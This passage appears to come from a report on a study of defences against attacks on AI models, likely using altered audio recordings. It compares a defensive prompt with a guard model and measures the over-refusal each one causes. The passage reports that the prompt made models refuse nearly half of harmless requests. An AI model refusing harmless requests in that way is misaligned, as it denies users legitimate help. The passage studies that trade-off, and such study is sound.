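The prompt was much more effective than the guard but made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. For each point by which the defences lowered the average attack success rate, the prompt added 1.6 points of over-refusal and the guard added 1.7. In everyday use, more harmless requests would be refused for each harmful answer avoided, because most requests are harmless.

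The researchers did not test any defence that involves training, so it is unknown whether including altered recordings in the safety data would offer a better trade-off. A team that tries this should compare the result with its old model plus a defensive prompt, which takes only minutes to write.
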